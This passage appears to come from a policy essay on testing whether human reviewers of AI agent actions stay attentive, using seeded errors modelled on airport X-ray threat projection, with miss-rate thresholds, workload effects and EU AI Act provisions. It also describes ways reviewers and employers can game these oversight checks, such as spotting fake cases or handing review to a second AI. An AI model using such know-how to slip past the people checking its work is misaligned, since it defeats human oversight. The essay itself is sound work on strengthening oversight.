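The system can also log whether a reviewer opened the evidence. An official who refuses a benefit because of the applicant's income without opening the income record probably hasn't checked the income, unless the screen already showed the figure. Opening the record is much weaker evidence that the official reviewed it carefully, since the doctors in Chanda's study had to rate every source and still dropped correct answers.

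The rate at which reviewers overrule the AI is no better a sign of attention than the approval rate. If 10 of 200 outputs are wrong, someone who rejects 10 at random overrules the AI as often as a perfect reviewer, but catches on average only 0.5 of the 10 errors.

Real errors are too rare to show quickly how well a reviewer catches them. If 1 action in 200 is dangerous, a reviewer who sees 200 actions a day would take 30 working days to see 30 real errors, and someone else would have to check all 6,000 actions to find them. With 10 seeded errors a day, the reviewer would see 30 in three days. Seeded errors are also the only one of these signs that measures the overseer's job, which is catching errors.

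The errors have to be ones that competent people would agree on. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. (Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.) But the mistakes that everyone recognises are often the easiest to spot, so a reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of real errors than of these.

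### False threats in airport screening

Airports have used seeded errors in live work for more than twenty years, in a practice called threat image projection. While a screener checks X-ray images of bags, the machine sometimes adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, or shows an image of a bag that doesn't exist. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine displays a message that the threat was a test. If they don't respond in time, it shows them what they missed. It records each result.

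Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005), in "Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance", examined whether these records can be used to judge individual screeners. They strongly recommended pooling each person's results until there are enough for a statistical analysis. They also advised using a large library of images that represent the real threats and allowing for how hard each image is. A knife seen edge-on in a cluttered bag, for example, is harder to spot than a gun in an empty one.

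The records can also show when the job itself is causing misses. In "When and Why Threats Go Undetected", Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) analysed such records from an Australian airport and found that screeners detected fewer threats when images came quickly and the session lasted longer than about ten minutes. Under EU aviation rules, a screener facing a continuous flow of images should normally stop after 20 minutes and not review any more for at least 10. The AI Act sets no such time limit for people who oversee AI.

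Seeding errors may also make people better at finding real ones. In "Rare items often missed in visual searches", a 2005 paper by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for a tool among other objects. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. If seeded errors make up 5 percent of a reviewer's cases, errors are no longer rare, and the reviewer may look harder at everything. But the reviewer's score describes performance under seeding, and performance would probably fall if the employer stopped.

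Good results on projected images also don't guarantee that screeners will stop somebody who is trying to evade them. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers got prohibited items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although American screeners had worked with projected threats for years. The testers hid some items on their bodies, so the result isn't a direct measure of X-ray screening, but it is still a good reason to run occasional tests designed outside the regular seeding programme.

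### Setting the threshold

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 agent actions a day, 10 of which are seeded errors, and the employer flags anyone who misses 5 or more of 30. If the reviewer misses each seeded error with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* misses in 30 is

C(30, *k*) × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(30 − *k*)

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 30 they miss. The table gives the results for a poor reviewer, who finds 80 percent of seeded errors (*m* = 0.2), and a good one, who finds 95 percent (*m* = 0.05).

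| Misses in 30 | Finds 80% | Finds 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 12.7% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 4.5% |
| 5 or more (flagged) | 74.5% | 1.6% |

The rule catches the poor reviewer about three times in four and rarely flags the good one. A stricter rule, with a threshold of 4 misses, would catch the poor reviewer 88 percent of the time but wrongly flag the good one 6 percent of the time. As with the warning thresholds in cars, the employer has to trade missed lapses against false alarms.

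With a false-alarm rate of 1.6 percent per three-day period, the rule would wrongly flag a good reviewer about once a year, since a working year of 225 days contains 75 such periods. If one reviewer in ten is poor, about one flag in six will fall on a good reviewer. Requiring two flags in a row would cut wrong flags to about 1 in 4,000 pairs of periods, but it would catch a poor reviewer in only 55 percent of pairs.

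The calculation also depends on the seeded errors being clear. Suppose 3 of the 30 are debatable and a good reviewer approves half of those. That reviewer misses 9.5 percent of seeded errors on average, and the rule wrongly flags the reviewer about 12 percent of the time instead of 1.6 percent.

An employer could get faster or more reliable results with more seeding. The next table is for a reviewer who spends an eight-hour day on 200 actions, or 2.4 minutes on each.

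| Seeded errors a day | Time they take | Rule for flagging | Days needed | Poor reviewer flagged | Good reviewer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 min | 5 of 30 | 3 | 74% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 72 min | 5 of 30 | 1 | 74% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 24 min | 8 of 60 | 6 | 93% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 48 min | 8 of 60 | 3 | 93% | 1.0% |

To get an answer in one day instead of three, the reviewer must spend another 48 minutes a day on fake cases, which somebody also has to write. At 30 fake cases a day, a reviewer would see 6,750 a year, more than the 6,000 images that EU aviation rules require in a library when airports use projected threats as on-the-job training.

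Seeding can't match the speed of a car's monitor. A car can warn its driver within seconds of a single look away from the road, but collecting 30 results would take 72 minutes even if every action were a seeded error. One missed error reveals little, since the good reviewer misses at least one of 30 about 79 percent of the time. If 1 in 200 real actions is dangerous, the poor reviewer will let through about one real error every five days, so some harm may happen before the reviewer is flagged. Fast signs, such as a five-second approval, are therefore still useful for immediate reminders, and seeded errors for judging whether oversight works.

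### Responding to a flag

Most AI systems can wait for an answer, unlike a car in traffic, so the response to inattention can be gentler. The mildest response is to flag the mistake as soon as a reviewer approves a seeded error and show what was wrong, as the X-ray machine does. If the reviewer's score stays low, the employer can temporarily move them to other work, add a second reviewer, cut the workload or halt the AI system.

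The AI Act already requires a second person in one case, remote biometric identification, which includes picking out a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Two reviewers who each find 80 percent of errors would together miss only 4 percent if their misses were fully independent. That is unlikely, because both may find the same error hard to see, and a second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may simply agree with it.

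A lockout, the toughest response to a driver short of stopping the car, can make oversight worse in an office. If five reviewers handle 1,000 actions a day and the employer removes one of them, the other four get 250 each instead of 200 and may miss more problems. To prevent this, the employer has to reduce the team's workload at the same time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that when the load exceeds what the reviewers can handle, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. It also notes that automated rules can deal with low-risk, reversible actions.

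The car rules give little guidance on when to halt the whole system. A car that stops in its lane puts people at risk for a few minutes, whereas a benefits system that stops may delay payments to families for weeks. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to think the AI system may present a risk, but it doesn't mention failed oversight as a reason. A regulator could add this reason and require the deployer to have enough staff to decide urgent cases by hand during the suspension.

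### Gaming the test

Drivers hang weights on steering wheels to fool the monitoring system, and overseers will look for similar ways around attention checks. They may learn to recognise seeded errors by their style, or warn each other that a certain fake case is going round. An X-ray machine can add the same knife to almost any bag, but a seeded dangerous command has to fit the session it appears in, or a reviewer will spot it because it looks out of place. It helps to have a large and changing library of seeded errors, and to base some of them on real errors that reviewers missed.

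A reviewer could also pass the test by rejecting nearly everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar, treats oversight as effective when it reduces harm, including harm caused by the human's own interventions. The employer should therefore count how often a reviewer rejects good outputs. Someone who finds 80 percent of seeded errors but also rejects 30 percent of sound cases may be doing harm that the first figure doesn't measure.

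Like a gaze camera in a car, a test that uses well-made seeded errors is hard to cheat, because the easiest way to find the errors is to read the case. But a reviewer can get around it by having a second AI do the reading. If that AI is good, the reviewer will score very well, but nobody will be looking for the errors that both AIs miss. An employer that allows this should test reviewers on errors that the second AI is known to miss.

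Employers can also inflate their test scores by seeding only obvious errors. Euro NCAP has the same problem with carmakers' dossiers and uses spot checks to deal with it. An auditor could test reviewers with errors the employer has never seen and compare the results with the reported scores. The provider is better placed than most deployers to build the seeding function and block seeded errors from taking effect, while the deployer has to run the tests and set the workload.

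### Keeping records

The San Antonio car kept a better record of where the driver was looking than of what the automation had detected, and records of overseers could be just as one-sided. If the log contains only approval times and missed errors, a reader will conclude that the reviewer was careless. The log should also show what the AI displayed, what evidence was available, how many cases were waiting and how long the reviewer had been working.

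The AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, as long as those logs are under their control. AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the one the person finally chose, which would show every case where the overseer overruled it. A separate draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging. Neither of the Act's two articles requires a record of the overseer's workload.

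An employer that seeded 10 errors a day would have over 1,100 results for each reviewer after six months. It could sort them by hour to see whether a reviewer catches fewer errors in the late afternoon, which it couldn't tell from a three-day count.

### Objections

Unions and privacy groups could object that this is workplace surveillance. The ADDW rules limit the problem by requiring the car to delete its data at once and never share it, but an employer can't measure detection over three days without keeping the results. "A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes" (Ravid et al., 2022) also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and some evidence that it raises stress.

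Seeded errors are less intrusive than most alternatives because they don't require a camera or any record of what reviewers do between decisions. Ravid's group also found that workers think better of monitoring that is open and less invasive, so employers should announce the seeding and agree in advance who sees the results. I would also bar employers from using the scores to decide dismissal or pay, at least until a retest has confirmed them. A camera would raise harder legal questions. Langer and colleagues point out that the AI Act restricts systems that infer emotions but allows those that detect physical states such as fatigue, and that fatigue may itself be a sign of depression. An AI tool that scores overseers' behaviour could also count as high-risk under the Act's employment category, and would then need human oversight of its own.

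AESIA's worry about real use is the most serious practical objection. If a reviewer approves a seeded error and the system fails to block it, the employer has caused the harm it was trying to prevent. With 100 good reviewers who each see 2,250 seeded errors a year and miss 5 percent of them, about 11,000 would be approved in total. About one of those would take effect if the block fails once in 10,000 times. By comparison, raising one poor reviewer's detection rate from 80 to 95 percent would stop about 32 real errors a year, if 1 real action in 200 is dangerous.

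The comparison favours seeding in this example, but only if one escaped error does no more harm than the real errors it helps to prevent. That is plausible for a command whose effects someone can undo but not for an insulin dose, so AESIA is right to keep those tests out of live treatment. Benefit offices could take a middle course and invent the whole applicant, as airports do with bags, so that a wrong decision affects nobody. The employer also has to keep the fake decisions out of its statistics and any data it uses to train the AI.

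The rule may also become a formality. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for proof of human oversight often point to an organisational chart. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. A detection rate is harder to produce from a template, though an employer can still inflate it by testing overseers with easy errors.

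Finally, monitoring could excuse a badly designed task, because an employer could use attention scores to blame the reviewer. If an engineer gets hundreds of prompts that don't explain what a command will do, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes, a low score mostly reflects the poor prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives a hypothetical example in which one safeguard sends its reviewer five actions a day and another sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth approval, the second reviewer is primed to keep clicking.

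The employer can also use the seeded errors to detect this, if it tests the task before it tests the team. A few trained reviewers should first go through the same errors with no time limit. If they find only 60 percent, closer attention won't get an ordinary reviewer to 80, and the employer has to improve the information on the screen or stop relying on human review. If they find 95 percent and the working team finds 80, the employer should next halve the team's workload for a week. Ten reviewers with 10 seeded errors each per day produce 500 results in five days, enough to measure the team's detection rate to within about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the rate rises to 92 percent, the workload was the main problem, and the regulator should require the employer to reduce it.
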